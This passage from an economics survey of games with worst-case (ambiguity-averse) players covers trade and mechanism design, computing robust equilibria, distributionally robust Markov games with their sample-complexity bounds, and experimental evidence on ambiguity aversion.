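| Contract as it stands | −0.2 | −1 |
| The two players swap sides | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| They cancel the contract | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer swapping or cancelling the contract to keeping it. Kajii and Ui argue that such a trade shouldn't count as speculation, since it reduces the players' exposure to ambiguity. So whether worst-case players trade more or less depends on what they own at the start. This also makes the theory harder. In *Interim efficient allocations under uncertainty*, Kajii and Ui (2009) find that their condition for no mutually beneficial trade is sufficient for worst-case players but no longer necessary.

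### Why ordinary traders leave gains on the table

Trade can also create value, as when a buyer wants a house more than its owner does. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied one seller with a private cost and one buyer with a private value, drawn independently from overlapping intervals. They proved that no trading rule can have the following properties together:

- trade takes place whenever the value exceeds the cost, and never when it is lower;
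- both traders find it best to report truthfully;
- both are willing to take part;
- nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.

Suppose cost and value are both uniform between 0 and 1. A buyer can always pretend to have a slightly lower value, so a truthful rule must give a buyer with value v an expected profit of at least v²/2, which averages ⅙ over all buyers. Sellers also need ⅙ on average, but the gains from trade average only ⅙ in total, so someone would have to supply the other ⅙.

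Economists are still looking for exceptions among expected-utility traders. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines when two people can trade two assets efficiently.

### How worst-case preferences can remove the conflict

The strongest positive result is for players who follow Wald's rule, whose prior sets allow every distribution over the other players' types. De Castro and Yannelis prove in *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility* that these are the only preferences under which every efficient allocation is *incentive compatible*, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their type.

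One direction, that an efficient allocation gives worst-case players no reason to lie about their type, has a short proof when each player's tastes and possessions depend only on their own type. Suppose a player of type A would do better by claiming to be type B. Now change the allocation so that type A gets by telling the truth what it would have got by lying. When the other players meet type A, they now receive what they already received when they met type B. They face no new outcomes, so their worst outcome is no worse than before. Type A gains and nobody loses, so the original allocation wasn't efficient. Expected-utility players would object to the change because they care how often each outcome occurs.

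An allocation is "efficient" here if no other allocation is better by the players' own worst-case values. *Incentive Compatibility under Ambiguity* extends the result to groups, showing that these allocations are also the ones that withstand a certain kind of joint misreporting.

Incentive compatibility makes truth-telling one equilibrium, but there may also be bad ones. De Castro, Liu and Yannelis studied implementation for worst-case players in 2017. Guo and Yannelis studied the stricter version, in which the equilibria must produce exactly the desired outcomes, in *Full Implementation under Ambiguity* (2021). They found conditions that are necessary and almost sufficient for general prior sets, and simpler sufficient conditions for players who follow Wald's rule.

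### A trade with two types on each side

Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 9 and the buyer's value is 1 or 10. Trade is worthwhile unless the cost is 9 and the value is 1. Suppose also that a rule carries out every worthwhile trade at a price halfway between the reported cost and value, so the price is 0.5, 5 or 9.5.

In the table, a "strong" partner is a seller with cost 0 or a buyer with value 10, and a "weak" partner is a seller with cost 9 or a buyer with value 1.

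| Trader | Report | Payoff with a strong partner | Payoff with a weak partner | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 10 | 10 (true) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 1 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer, value 1 | 1 (true) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 | −4 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Seller, cost 0 | 0 (true) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller, cost 9 | 9 (true) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0 | −4 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Traders who consider every distribution possible do better to report truthfully in all four cases. Their worst-case payoff from doing so is never negative, so everyone is willing to take part. The buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so the rule needs no subsidy.

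An expected-utility buyer with value 10 who thinks both costs equally likely would lie, since lying yields 4.75 and honesty 2.75. Other prices would not fix this. To tell the truth, that buyer must expect at least 4.5, because posing as a low-value buyer saves 9 in half of all cases. A seller with cost 0 must also expect at least 4.5, for the same reason. If all types are equally likely, these minimum payoffs average 4.5 in total, while the gains from trade average 3.

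Traders don't have to be completely ignorant to be honest. Let ℓ be the lowest probability of a strong partner that a trader allows. The buyer with value 10 then values honesty at 0.5 + 4.5ℓ and lying at 9.5ℓ, so the halfway price keeps traders honest as long as ℓ is at most 0.1. Prices of 1, 5 and 9 keep them honest for ℓ up to 0.2. Expected-utility traders would also be honest at those prices if they believed that only 20% of partners were strong. Worst-case traders are honest even if half of all partners are strong, provided their information doesn't rule out 20%.

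### Traders who know only the averages

In *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, Wolitzky (2016) lets costs and values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and assumes that each trader knows the other's average, c* for the seller's cost and v* for the buyer's value, but little else. One possible reason is that the traders start with a common prior, but neither knows how much the other has since learned about their own cost or value. New information changes the spread of a trader's estimates but not their average. Wolitzky regards completely unrestricted beliefs as rather extreme, because traders are then always certain that they won't trade.

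If the prior sets include certain distributions concentrated on two points, efficient trade without a subsidy is possible exactly when

$$\frac{c^*}{1-c^*}\ln\frac{1}{c^*}+\frac{1-v^*}{v^*}\ln\frac{1}{1-v^*}\ \ge\ 1.$$

When the average cost and average value are both one half, as in the uniform example, the left side is about 1.39, so efficient trade is possible. When the average cost is 0.25 and the average value is 0.75, the left side is 0.92, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result holds again. Honesty is harder to sustain in the second case because traders who are confident of a deal are more tempted to haggle.

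Wolitzky's trading rule gives each trader a share of the gain that depends only on that trader's own report. Traders report truthfully because the worst case changes with the report. For a buyer who reports v, the worst case is that the seller's cost is either 0 or just high enough to prevent a gain, with probabilities that keep the average cost at c*. If c* is 0.5, a buyer with value 0.8 who reports truthfully trades with probability 0.375 in the worst case. Reporting 0.7 would get a better price but cut this probability to 0.286, and the buyer's worst-case payoff would fall from 0.065 to 0.060. An expected-utility buyer who reports slightly less than the true value loses only trades that were worth almost nothing.

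If c* is at least v*, a simpler rule is enough. It sets a reference price between the two averages, which the traders use if both accept it. If one refuses, any worthwhile trade takes place at that trader's own cost or value. With averages of 0.6 for the cost and 0.4 for the value, and a reference price of 0.5, a buyer with value 0.55 gains nothing by lying, because he can imagine that the cost is certainly 0.6, so no report guarantees a profit. A buyer with value 0.8 also gains nothing, because any report above 0.6 gives him the same price and a lower one might prevent trade. Some traders are merely indifferent between honesty and lying, but Wolitzky shows that when c* is strictly above v*, a small change to the prices ensures that honesty is not weakly dominated.

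More ambiguity can make efficient trade easier or harder. Wolitzky proves that efficient trade is possible only if the expected gains from trade cover the least that honest traders must earn, under every independent distribution the traders consider possible. A wider prior set lowers those minimum earnings but adds distributions that must meet this condition. When traders are certain that a deal is worthwhile, efficient trade is easy, but adding a more pessimistic prior can make it impossible. Bodoh-Creed found in 2012 that the subsidy needed for efficient trade shrinks as ambiguity grows.

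### Rules that a seller keeps vague on purpose

Designers can also create ambiguity themselves. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017) show in *The design of ambiguous mechanisms* that a seller facing a worst-case buyer can earn more by committing to a selling rule but hiding some of its features.

Suppose the buyer's value is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the item costs the seller nothing. The best posted price earns 3 on average. Instead, the seller announces nine possible rules without saying which one applies. Under rule k, a buyer who reports k gets nothing and pays nothing, and other buyers normally pay what they report. A buyer with value 10 who considers reporting 4 fears that rule 4 applies, so she sees no advantage in lying.

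Without a further adjustment, the seller would earn more under rule 1 than under rule 9, and the buyer might guess which one the seller had picked. The seller can remove this clue by giving buyers who report 10 a discount of 9 − k under rule k. The seller then earns 4.6 under every rule, out of a total value of 5.5. Each rule turns away only one type, so the loss shrinks as the number of types grows. In the 2012 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that with a continuous range of types, the best ambiguous mechanism leaves the buyer with nothing.

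The buyer's obvious defence is to randomise. A buyer with value 10 who picks a report from 1 to 9 at random earns at least 4 on average under every rule, while an honest report guarantees nothing. The scheme therefore works only if buyers don't believe that randomising hedges. In Saito's model, where δ measures that belief, the random report is worth 4δ, so a buyer with any δ above zero prefers it to honesty under a rule that leaves honest buyers with zero.

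Wolitzky replies that theorists usually assume no hedging, and repeats Raiffa's point that people who hedged this way would not show Ellsberg's pattern. But he also cites experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva in which some people strictly preferred to randomise. Liu, Song and Yannelis (2020) give a more reassuring reply in *Randomization under ambiguity*, though it concerns ordinary mechanisms. They prove that if players follow Wald's rule and are risk-averse or risk-neutral, every allocation that De Castro and Yannelis call efficient stays incentive compatible when players can randomise their reports, whichever way they value a coin toss. In the two-type trade, for example, the buyer with value 10 most fears the seller with cost 9, and any chance of lying lowers the buyer's payoff against that seller.

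Bose and Renou let the designer create ambiguity during a mechanism with several stages. This relies on a particular updating rule and on players who cannot commit to a plan. Wolitzky objects that these schemes require players to follow worst-case behaviour more thoroughly, because they must apply it to the mechanism itself or be inconsistent over time. A buyer who worries about an unknown seller's costs may not worry in the same way about a rule that the seller wrote.

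### When the designer is the worst-case player

A separate and larger literature studies designers of markets or contracts who hold a set of priors and pick the mechanism with the best guaranteed result. The participants need not be worst-case players. These papers use the same formula but contain little about how worst-case traders behave.

Zhou (2025) studies designers who have a prior about some of what the participants know but not about the rest, such as a seller who knows only certain quantiles of the distribution of buyers' values. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, warn that many mechanisms in this literature are fragile. A seller who knows only that the median value is 10 does best to post a price of 10, which guarantees an average revenue of 5. If the median is really 9.99, revenue could be zero, because every buyer might have a value just below the price. Ball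 and Kattwinkel propose adding all the priors close to the original set and solving the problem again.

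## How are the equilibria computed?

A worst-case player's best reply is usually easy to compute, but an equilibrium can be hard to compute even in two-player zero-sum games, which are the easiest games to solve when players maximise expected utility.

### A best reply is a linear programme

A *linear programme* maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves very large ones quickly. A player computing a worst-case best reply maximises a minimum over priors, which is not yet a linear programme. But if there are finitely many states and linear inequalities define the prior set, the inner minimum is a linear programme, so it has a *dual*, a maximisation with the same optimal value. Replacing the minimum with its dual leaves two maximisations, which merge into one.

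Take the choice between T and B again, with the probability of state 1 between 0.3 and 0.7. A player who chooses T with probability q expects 1 + 3q in state 1 and 3 − 3q in state 2. The inner problem is to minimise

$$p_1(1+3q)+p_2(3-3q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1+p_2=1,\ \ p_1\ge 0.3,\ \ p_2\ge 0.3.$$

Its dual is to maximise

$$z+0.3y_1+0.3y_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+y_1\le 1+3q,\ \ z+y_2\le 3-3q,\ \ y_1,y_2\ge 0.$$

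Here z is the amount the player gets in both states, and y₁ and y₂ are extras that come in only one state. Each extra is weighted by the lowest probability of its state. For B alone, z is 1 and y₂ is 2, which again gives 1.6. Every expression stays linear if q is also a variable, and the solution is then q = 1/3, with z = 2 and no extras. A solver also returns, for each state, how fast the optimum would rise if the payoff in that state rose slightly. Both rates are 0.5, and together they are the least favourable prior.

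In general, let the prior set consist of the distributions that satisfy $\sum_\omega P(\omega)c_k(\omega)\ge b_k$ for each k in some finite list, and let $h(a,\omega)$ be the expected payoff from action a in state ω, given the opponents' strategies. The best reply solves

$$\max_{\mu,z,y}\ z+\sum_k b_k y_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+\sum_k y_k c_k(\omega)\le\sum_a\mu(a)h(a,\omega)\ \text{ for every }\omega,$$

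where μ is a probability distribution over actions and every $y_k$ is at least zero. For an action-based best reply, the player can solve the inner problem once for each action and pick the action with the highest value.

### The zero-sum property disappears

The programme takes $h(a,\omega)$ as given, but $h(a,\omega)$ depends on how the opponents randomise. In an equilibrium those probabilities are also unknown, so the constraints contain products of different players' probabilities and are no longer linear. Each player's worst prior also changes with the opponents' play, so one cannot work out the worst priors first and then solve an ordinary game. In the earlier example, the least favourable probability of state 1 fell from 0.5 to 0.375 when the low-cost rival stopped expanding.

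Games between two expected-utility players contain the same products, except for *zero-sum* games, in which one player, Column, pays the other, Row, some amount U. Row can then solve a linear programme for the mixture that guarantees the highest U whichever column is played. This mixture is an equilibrium strategy because Column wants a low U, which is what Row is guarding against.

Now suppose that both are worst-case players with the same prior set. As in a pure bet, their values cannot add up to more than zero:

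$$\min_{P}E_P[U]+\min_{P}E_P[-U]=\min_{P}E_P[U]-\max_{P}E_P[U]\le 0,$$

with equality only if every prior gives U the same expected value. Row fears that the payment will be low and Column fears that it will be high, so each can lose value without the other gaining any.

In the following game, Column pays Row the amount shown. The unknown payment x is 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, and the players consider every prior possible.

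| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2 | x |
| **Down** | x | 1 |

Row treats x as 0 and Column treats it as 3, so both want to avoid it. (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are both equilibria. Row gets 2 in the first and 1 in the second, whereas in an ordinary zero-sum game Row gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. The usual linear programme gives a strategy for Row of playing Up with probability 1/3, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. This strategy is not part of any equilibrium, because Column would respond with Right, and Row would then do better by always playing Down.

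Any two-player game can be converted into a zero-sum game whose players guard against the worst prior. Let A and B be the payoff tables of Row and Column, and subtract a large enough constant from B that no cell of A + B is positive. In the new game, Column pays Row the amount in A in state 1 and the amount in −B in state 2. Row's worst case is always state 1 and Column's is always state 2, so their worst-case payoffs are A and B, and the equilibria are those of the original game.

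*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) uses a similar construction to prove that finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game between worst-case players is *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. No known algorithm solves the latter problem in polynomial time.

McMahan and colleagues also find a class of games whose equilibria are easier to compute. They write a player's worst-case payoff as the expected payoff under a central, or *nominal*, payoff table minus a penalty for uncertainty. If the possible errors in the table form a certain kind of ball with radius α, the penalty is α‖μ‖‖ν‖, where μ and ν are the two players' mixtures and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The length of μ is 1 for a single action and about 0.71 for an even mixture of two, so a player can reduce the penalty by mixing actions.

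Because this penalty multiplies the two mixtures, the uncertainty can still make the game as complicated as one that is not zero-sum. For some other balls, the penalty splits into a part that depends on the player's own mixture and a part that depends on the opponent's. A player cannot change the second part, so they can ignore it when choosing a mixture. The resulting game is equivalent to a zero-sum game with penalties, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if the penalties are strongly convex.

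### Robust games

In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed *robust games*, in which the players know only that the payoff table lies in some set. Each player maximises the lowest expected payoff that any table in the set gives, with the expectation taken only over the players' own randomising. Aghassi and Bertsimas used a fixed-point argument like the ones above to prove that a finite game with a bounded set of tables always has an equilibrium.

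If each possible table counts as a state, these are worst-case players who treat every distribution over the states as possible. The model also covers narrower sets of priors when nobody has private information, because a player's expected utility depends on the prior only through the average table it implies. A set of priors can therefore be replaced by a set of average tables. For T and B, the average table is (4p, 3 − 2p), with p between 0.3 and 0.7.

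Aghassi and Bertsimas's method applies when linear inequalities define the set of tables. They write down the linear programme for each player's best reply, together with the conditions for an optimal solution, and require all the players' conditions to hold at once. This gives a system of equations and inequalities in which different players' probabilities are multiplied together, as they are for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, Loizou (2015) looks for approximate solutions with general-purpose methods such as steepest descent, which repeatedly adjusts the variables in the direction that reduces a measure of error fastest.

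*Playing games in an uncertain world* (Gopalkrishnan and Varma, 2018) reduces games with a finite list of possible payoff tables to ordinary games. It gives each player a personal opponent, who picks the table and earns the negative of that player's payoff. Each player needs a separate opponent because the worst table can differ between players. A Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game gives an equilibrium of the original, so existing software can find one, but the number of players doubles.

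Their example with private information has three zero-sum tables. When the second table is the true one, Row knows only that it is the first or second, and Column knows only that it is the second or third. In equilibrium, Row guards against the first table, which Column knows is false, and values the game at 0. Column values it at −0.8, and the actual expected payment is 0.8.

Players who guard against errors in the table stay close to ordinary equilibrium if the errors are small. In *Robust games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017) prove for a broad class of games that every robust equilibrium is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the nominal game, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by deviating. For finite games, suppose the set contains the nominal table and no payoff differs from its nominal value by more than δ. A player's worst-case payoff is then at most δ below the nominal one. At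 a robust equilibrium, no deviation raises a player's worst-case payoff, so none can raise the nominal payoff by more than δ.

### Prior sets built from data

*Distributionally robust games* let players use partial information about probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes the two usual ways to build the prior set. One is to fix certain *moments*, such as the average and the spread, and the other is to include every distribution within some distance of a best estimate.

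Loizou uses moments to define the prior set. The players know the possible payoffs, their average, and a limit on how far the payoffs lie from that average. If players care only about expected payoffs, the table of average payoffs is all they need, and the game reduces to an ordinary one. Ambiguity about the rest of the distribution matters only if players also dislike risk. Loizou therefore has each player consider the average payoff in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5% of cases, and use the lowest such average over the prior set.

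A set built with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, leaves out any outcome to which the estimate gives zero probability. A company whose records show oil yields of 3, 5 and 10 would then rule out a yield of 4. A set built with the *Wasserstein distance* can include such outcomes, because this distance measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The three recorded yields average 6, so with a radius of 0.5 the worst average is 5.5, if lower yields are possible.

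A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions over infinitely many outcomes, but duality again makes the problem manageable. For K recorded values $\xi_k$ and a radius r, the worst expected value of a payoff u is, under mild conditions,

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_{\xi}\big[u(\xi)+\lambda|\xi-\xi_k|\big]-\lambda r\Big\}.$$

An imaginary adversary moves each recorded value to wherever it hurts most, at a price of λ per unit of distance.

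In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2025), each player has private data and fixes the penalty weight λ in advance instead of the radius. This makes them variational players, who penalize priors far from the data. For example, suppose a firm produces x units to sell at an uncertain price, and the penalty is λ times the squared distance. The firm then fears a price x/(2λ) below each recorded one. With λ = 5, it fears a drop of 0.1 if it produces 1 unit and 0.2 if it produces 2.

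Wang and colleagues find an equilibrium by repeated adjustment. In each round, every player draws one recorded value, finds the worst value near it, and takes a small step that would lower their cost if that worst value were true. After T rounds, the average squared distance from the equilibrium is of order 1/√T + ε, where ε is the total error that the players allow in their searches for the worst value. This guarantee requires the players' interests to be compatible enough for the steps to converge, and λ to be high enough. When λ is low, the players are more cautious and the equilibrium is harder to find, because the worst values shift quickly as the players adjust.

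As data accumulate, players can shrink their sets of priors. If state 1 occurred in 12 of 24 past cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for its probability is 0.3 to 0.7. If it occurred in 1,200 of 2,400, the interval is 0.48 to 0.52. The one-third mixture of T and B is worth 2 in both cases, but the worst case of B alone rises from 1.6 to 1.96, so the player gains much less from hedging.

*Data-driven Wasserstein distributionally robust generalized Nash equilibrium problems with heterogeneous uncertainty* (Pantazis, Franci and Grammatico, 2023) proves that, for its class of games, the robust game approaches the game with the true distributions as data accumulate. It also gives finite-sample guarantees. If a player's set contains the true distribution, the player's real expected payoff is at least the worst case that player calculated.

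### Guarding against the worst over many periods

In a *Markov game*, play moves between positions, called states in the literature, over several periods. The current position and everyone's actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next position. Such games are a standard model in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, often in a simulator that does not quite match the real world. In a *robust Markov game*, each player guards against the worst transition probabilities near the simulator's.

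The natural way to solve such a game is to work backwards from the last period. This requires the prior set to *factor* by position, meaning that the probabilities at one position don't restrict those at another. Suppose that a plan succeeds only if two steps succeed, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest chance of success is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Working backwards takes the worst value at each step separately and gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, although no single p produces that. Sets that factor are the rectangular sets that keep a player's plans consistent, but they include combinations that the evidence excludes. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without factoring, even a single player's problem is NP-hard in general.

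Most papers go further and give each combination of position and joint action a separate set, as *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) does for players who care about long-run averages. Mixing actions then no longer works as a hedge. If T and B lead to positions with the values used earlier, but each has its own unknown p, the worst p is 0.3 for T and 0.7 for B. The one-third mixture is worth the average of its parts, about 1.47, instead of 2. Within each period, action-based and distribution-based equilibria therefore coincide.

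Equilibria are still hard to compute. McMahan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an equilibrium exists when the number of periods is fixed and the prior set factors by position. But they also show that finding one is PPAD-hard for two players with opposed rewards, even with only two positions, two periods and no uncertainty about the rewards. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) uses a single payoff, which one player maximises and the other minimises, and a single uncertainty set. In other models, an equilibrium may not exist. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that adding an uncertainty set can eliminate a game's equilibrium, so its learning algorithm also has to handle games without one.

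### How much data do the players need?

Because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, much recent work aims for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In this kind of equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan at random and recommends to each player their part, and no player can raise their worst-case payoff by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Simple learning rules lead to such equilibria.

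The bounds below show how many simulated transitions are enough to come within ε of an equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms. There are S positions and H periods, player i has $A_i$ actions, and $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each period. In the rows with balls, each player allows for up to a share ρ of the probability moving to other positions, and D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. In the contamination model, ρ is instead the share of cases in which the worst position follows.

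| Result | Prior set | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A ball for each joint action | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Shi and colleagues, later model | A ball around the average over opponents' actions | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Wang, November 2026 | A ball for each joint action | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

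The first bound also covers Nash equilibria, but having enough data to identify one does not make it fast to compute. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, which is almost 10 million for ten players with five actions each. Jiao and Li avoided this growth by changing the kind of prior set. Shi and colleagues did the same in their later model, which *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends to games with very many positions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) avoids this growth with the original set.

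Computing the equilibria was difficult because averaging worst-case values can give a different result from averaging the transitions and then taking the worst case. Suppose that two positions are worth 0 and 1, that ρ is one half, and that a player's opponent randomises evenly between an action leading to the first position and one leading to the second. The two actions have worst-case values of 0 and ½, which average ¼. Averaging the transitions first gives each position probability one half, and the worst-case value is then 0. So a learner cannot simply pool observations from different joint actions, and no calculation from one observed transition gives the right answer on average.

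Wang's algorithm works backwards through the periods and has the players repeat the one-period game at each position. In every round they draw a joint action, and the simulator returns a batch of n next positions. Each player calculates their own worst case from the batch and shifts towards actions that have done well. Using a batch adds an average error of at most 1/(2√n) of the range of values, however many positions there are. To reach accuracy ε, the batch size and the number of rounds must each grow as 1/ε², so the number of samples drawn at each position grows as 1/ε⁴.

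For games with five actions per player, ten periods, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the new bound is lower than the first only when there are eight or more players, if the omitted constants and logarithms are similar.

All four results assume a simulator that the learner can start from any position. Learning during actual play is harder, because the worst case may lead to positions that the learner rarely or never visits. Wang reports that Lu and colleagues proved efficient learning impossible in this setting without further assumptions, even for a single player. A 2023 algorithm by Ma and colleagues handles several players, but *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that it allows only very small prior sets. With 100 positions, ten periods, ε = 0.5 and a lowest positive transition probability of 0.01, the radius of the prior set can be at most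 0.001.

### Players who count only the worst outcome

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, study a more extreme kind of pessimist. In their games, a token moves along the edges of a graph. At some points a player chooses the next edge, and at others it is chosen at random. The payoffs depend on where the token stops. An *extreme pessimist* values a strategy at the lowest payoff that has positive probability, and an *extreme optimist* values it at the highest.

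If no payoff is negative, such players always have an equilibrium, and an algorithm can construct one in polynomial time. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player a value in a given range is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. If every player is an extreme optimist, this decision takes only polynomial time. For players with a standard, more moderate measure of risk, Brice and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

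The problem is simpler with extreme pessimists because the exact probabilities no longer matter. An extreme pessimist prefers a sure dollar to a lottery that pays 40 dollars or nothing, whatever the odds. A worst-case player who knows that the chance of winning is between 0.1 and 0.2 values the lottery at 4 dollars and chooses it over the sure dollar. Extreme pessimists also assume the worst about their own randomizing. They value any mixture of T and B at 0, since T might come up in state 2, while a worst-case player who considers every prior possible values the one-third mixture at 2. An extreme pessimist's values jump when the probability of a bad outcome reaches zero, because even a tiny chance of it counts as much as certainty, so the usual fixed-point proof of existence does not apply.

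## Do people in experiments play like worst-case players?

Most laboratory games test theories in which players are unsure of each other's choices, rather than the related theories of Kajii and Ui and of Yang. Subjects usually see a table of everyone's payoffs, so they have no doubt about the state, but they do not know which action the other person will choose. In Kajii and Ui's model, the other person's choice causes no ambiguity by itself, because the players know each other's strategies.

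The two kinds of doubt overlap, because someone who doesn't know how cautious an opponent is could treat that caution as part of the state. But an experimenter can control the contents of an urn much more easily than a subject's beliefs about other people's caution.

### Theories of doubt about opponents

These theories differ mainly in how far a player's beliefs may depart from the opponent's actual strategy. In Lo's Beliefs Equilibrium, a player holds a set of priors over the opponent's strategies, and every strategy in the set must be a best reply for the opponent. Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, also uses sets of priors, but allows them to include strategies that are not best replies, as long as they include the one the opponent actually plays.

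In 1994 James Dow and Sérgio Werlang instead used capacities, the weights from the Choquet model that need not add up to one. A player might give a weight of 0.8 to the opponent's best reply and 0 to every other action. If the player is cautious, they evaluate each option as if the missing 0.2 belonged to whichever of the opponent's actions would hurt them most. Massimo Marinacci uses the size of this shortfall to compare how ambiguous different beliefs are.

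Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, use a simple version with two numbers. A player has a best guess π about the opponent, which gives positive probability only to best replies, and values an action at

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_\pi[u]+\varepsilon\,\big[a\min u+(1-a)\max u\big].$$

The minimum and maximum run over everything the opponent could do. The number ε measures the player's lack of confidence in the guess, and a measures pessimism. When a is 1, the formula describes a worst-case player who considers possible every distribution that gives each action at least 1 − ε times its probability under π. Rothe derives the same formula by assuming that the opponent is rational with probability 1 − ε and could otherwise do anything.

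Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, fix the size and shape of the prior set and let the equilibrium determine where it lies. They treat an urn whose probability of white is between 0.2 and 0.6 as exactly as ambiguous as one whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, because one range is the other shifted by 0.1. An equilibrium then exists for any degree of optimism or pessimism, provided that there is some action to which every prior in the set gives positive probability. Hartmann and Kelsey's players choose pure actions, as in an action-based equilibrium, whereas Azrieli and Teper's optimists had no equilibrium because they compared mixtures.

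### Why these theories predict so little

One of two difficulties Kajii and Ui raise with theories of this kind is that beliefs become part of the equilibrium. Every ordinary Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and extreme pessimism can support others, so the theory often rules out fewer outcomes than Nash equilibrium does. A modeller then needs another rule to discard equilibria, which is one reason Kajii and Ui prefer to add states instead.

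Hartmann and Kelsey's own example shows the problem. Two people who cannot communicate each choose between going to a cinema, going to a restaurant and staying at home. Meeting at the cinema gives each of them 2, and meeting at the restaurant gives each 1. Going alone gives −4 at the cinema and −1 at the restaurant, and staying at home gives 0 whatever the other person does. Without ambiguity, the pure equilibria are the three in which both make the same choice. With suitable ambiguity and mix of optimism and pessimism, all nine combinations of choices can be equilibria.

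Most of that freedom comes from optimism. Suppose both players are purely pessimistic, and each expects the other at the cinema but allows a probability of up to d that the other goes to the restaurant. Going to the cinema is then worth 2 − 6d, so meeting there stops being an equilibrium when d exceeds one third. Similarly, meeting at the restaurant is worth 1 − 2d and stops being an equilibrium when d exceeds one half. The only other equilibrium, which exists for any d, is for both to stay at home.

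The other difficulty is that in games with several stages, especially those with more than two players, it is unclear how a player should revise non-additive beliefs about opponents after seeing some of their moves. Rothe uses the Dempster–Shafer rule, which for ambiguity-averse players amounts to maximum-likelihood updating, but other rules are possible.

### Separating ambiguity aversion from risk aversion

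Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, classified subjects by how they played games they met only once. In the main treatment, 32% were ambiguity-loving, 46% neutral and 22% ambiguity-averse. If these figures are right, at most about a fifth of the subjects were worst-case players. Ivanov used subjects' stated beliefs about their opponents to separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion, but subjects were not paid for accurate answers. Those who misreported their beliefs could have been misclassified.

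Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, avoided stated beliefs by using only choices in games. In the main game, the row player had these payoffs, in Canadian dollars:

| Row player's action | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 14 |
| B | 14 | 25 |
| C | 18 | 18 |

The column player does better with X against A or B, and with Y against C.

A risk-neutral expected-utility player never chooses C, because at least one of A and B is worth 19.5 or more under any prior. But a worst-case player who does not randomise may choose C, as with γ in Kajii and Ui's example. The player does not have to be very unsure. If the probability of X lies within w of one half, A and B each have a worst-case value of 19.5 − 11w, which falls below C's value of 18 once w exceeds 0.14.

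Risk aversion can also make C attractive, so Calford measured risk aversion and ambiguity aversion with other games. For ambiguity aversion, subjects chose between a bet that paid $30.10 if a red ball was drawn from an urn of unknown composition and one that paid $30 if a red ball was drawn from an urn that was half red. For risk aversion, they chose between a sure $15 and two gambles with higher average payoffs. A row player who is averse to neither risk nor ambiguity should not play C. If the column player knows this, they should play X, and the row player should then play A. For everyone else, all three actions are reasonable.

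There were 206 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Calford analysed 116 of them, after removing those who made a mistake on the comprehension questions or chose the middle gamble. The table shows how many played A.

| | Neutral to ambiguity | Averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | 74% of 57 | 58% of 19 |
| High risk aversion | 61% of 18 | 41% of 22 |

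Subjects averse to both risk and ambiguity played A significantly less often than subjects averse to neither (p = 0.006). Ambiguity aversion alone made a difference of 16 percentage points, but in groups this small that could easily be chance (p = 0.194), as could the difference for risk aversion alone (p = 0.307). The two attitudes also tend to go together. Of the highly risk-averse subjects, 55% disliked ambiguity, compared with 25% of the others, so if a study measured only one attitude, its estimate of that attitude's effect would include some of the other's.

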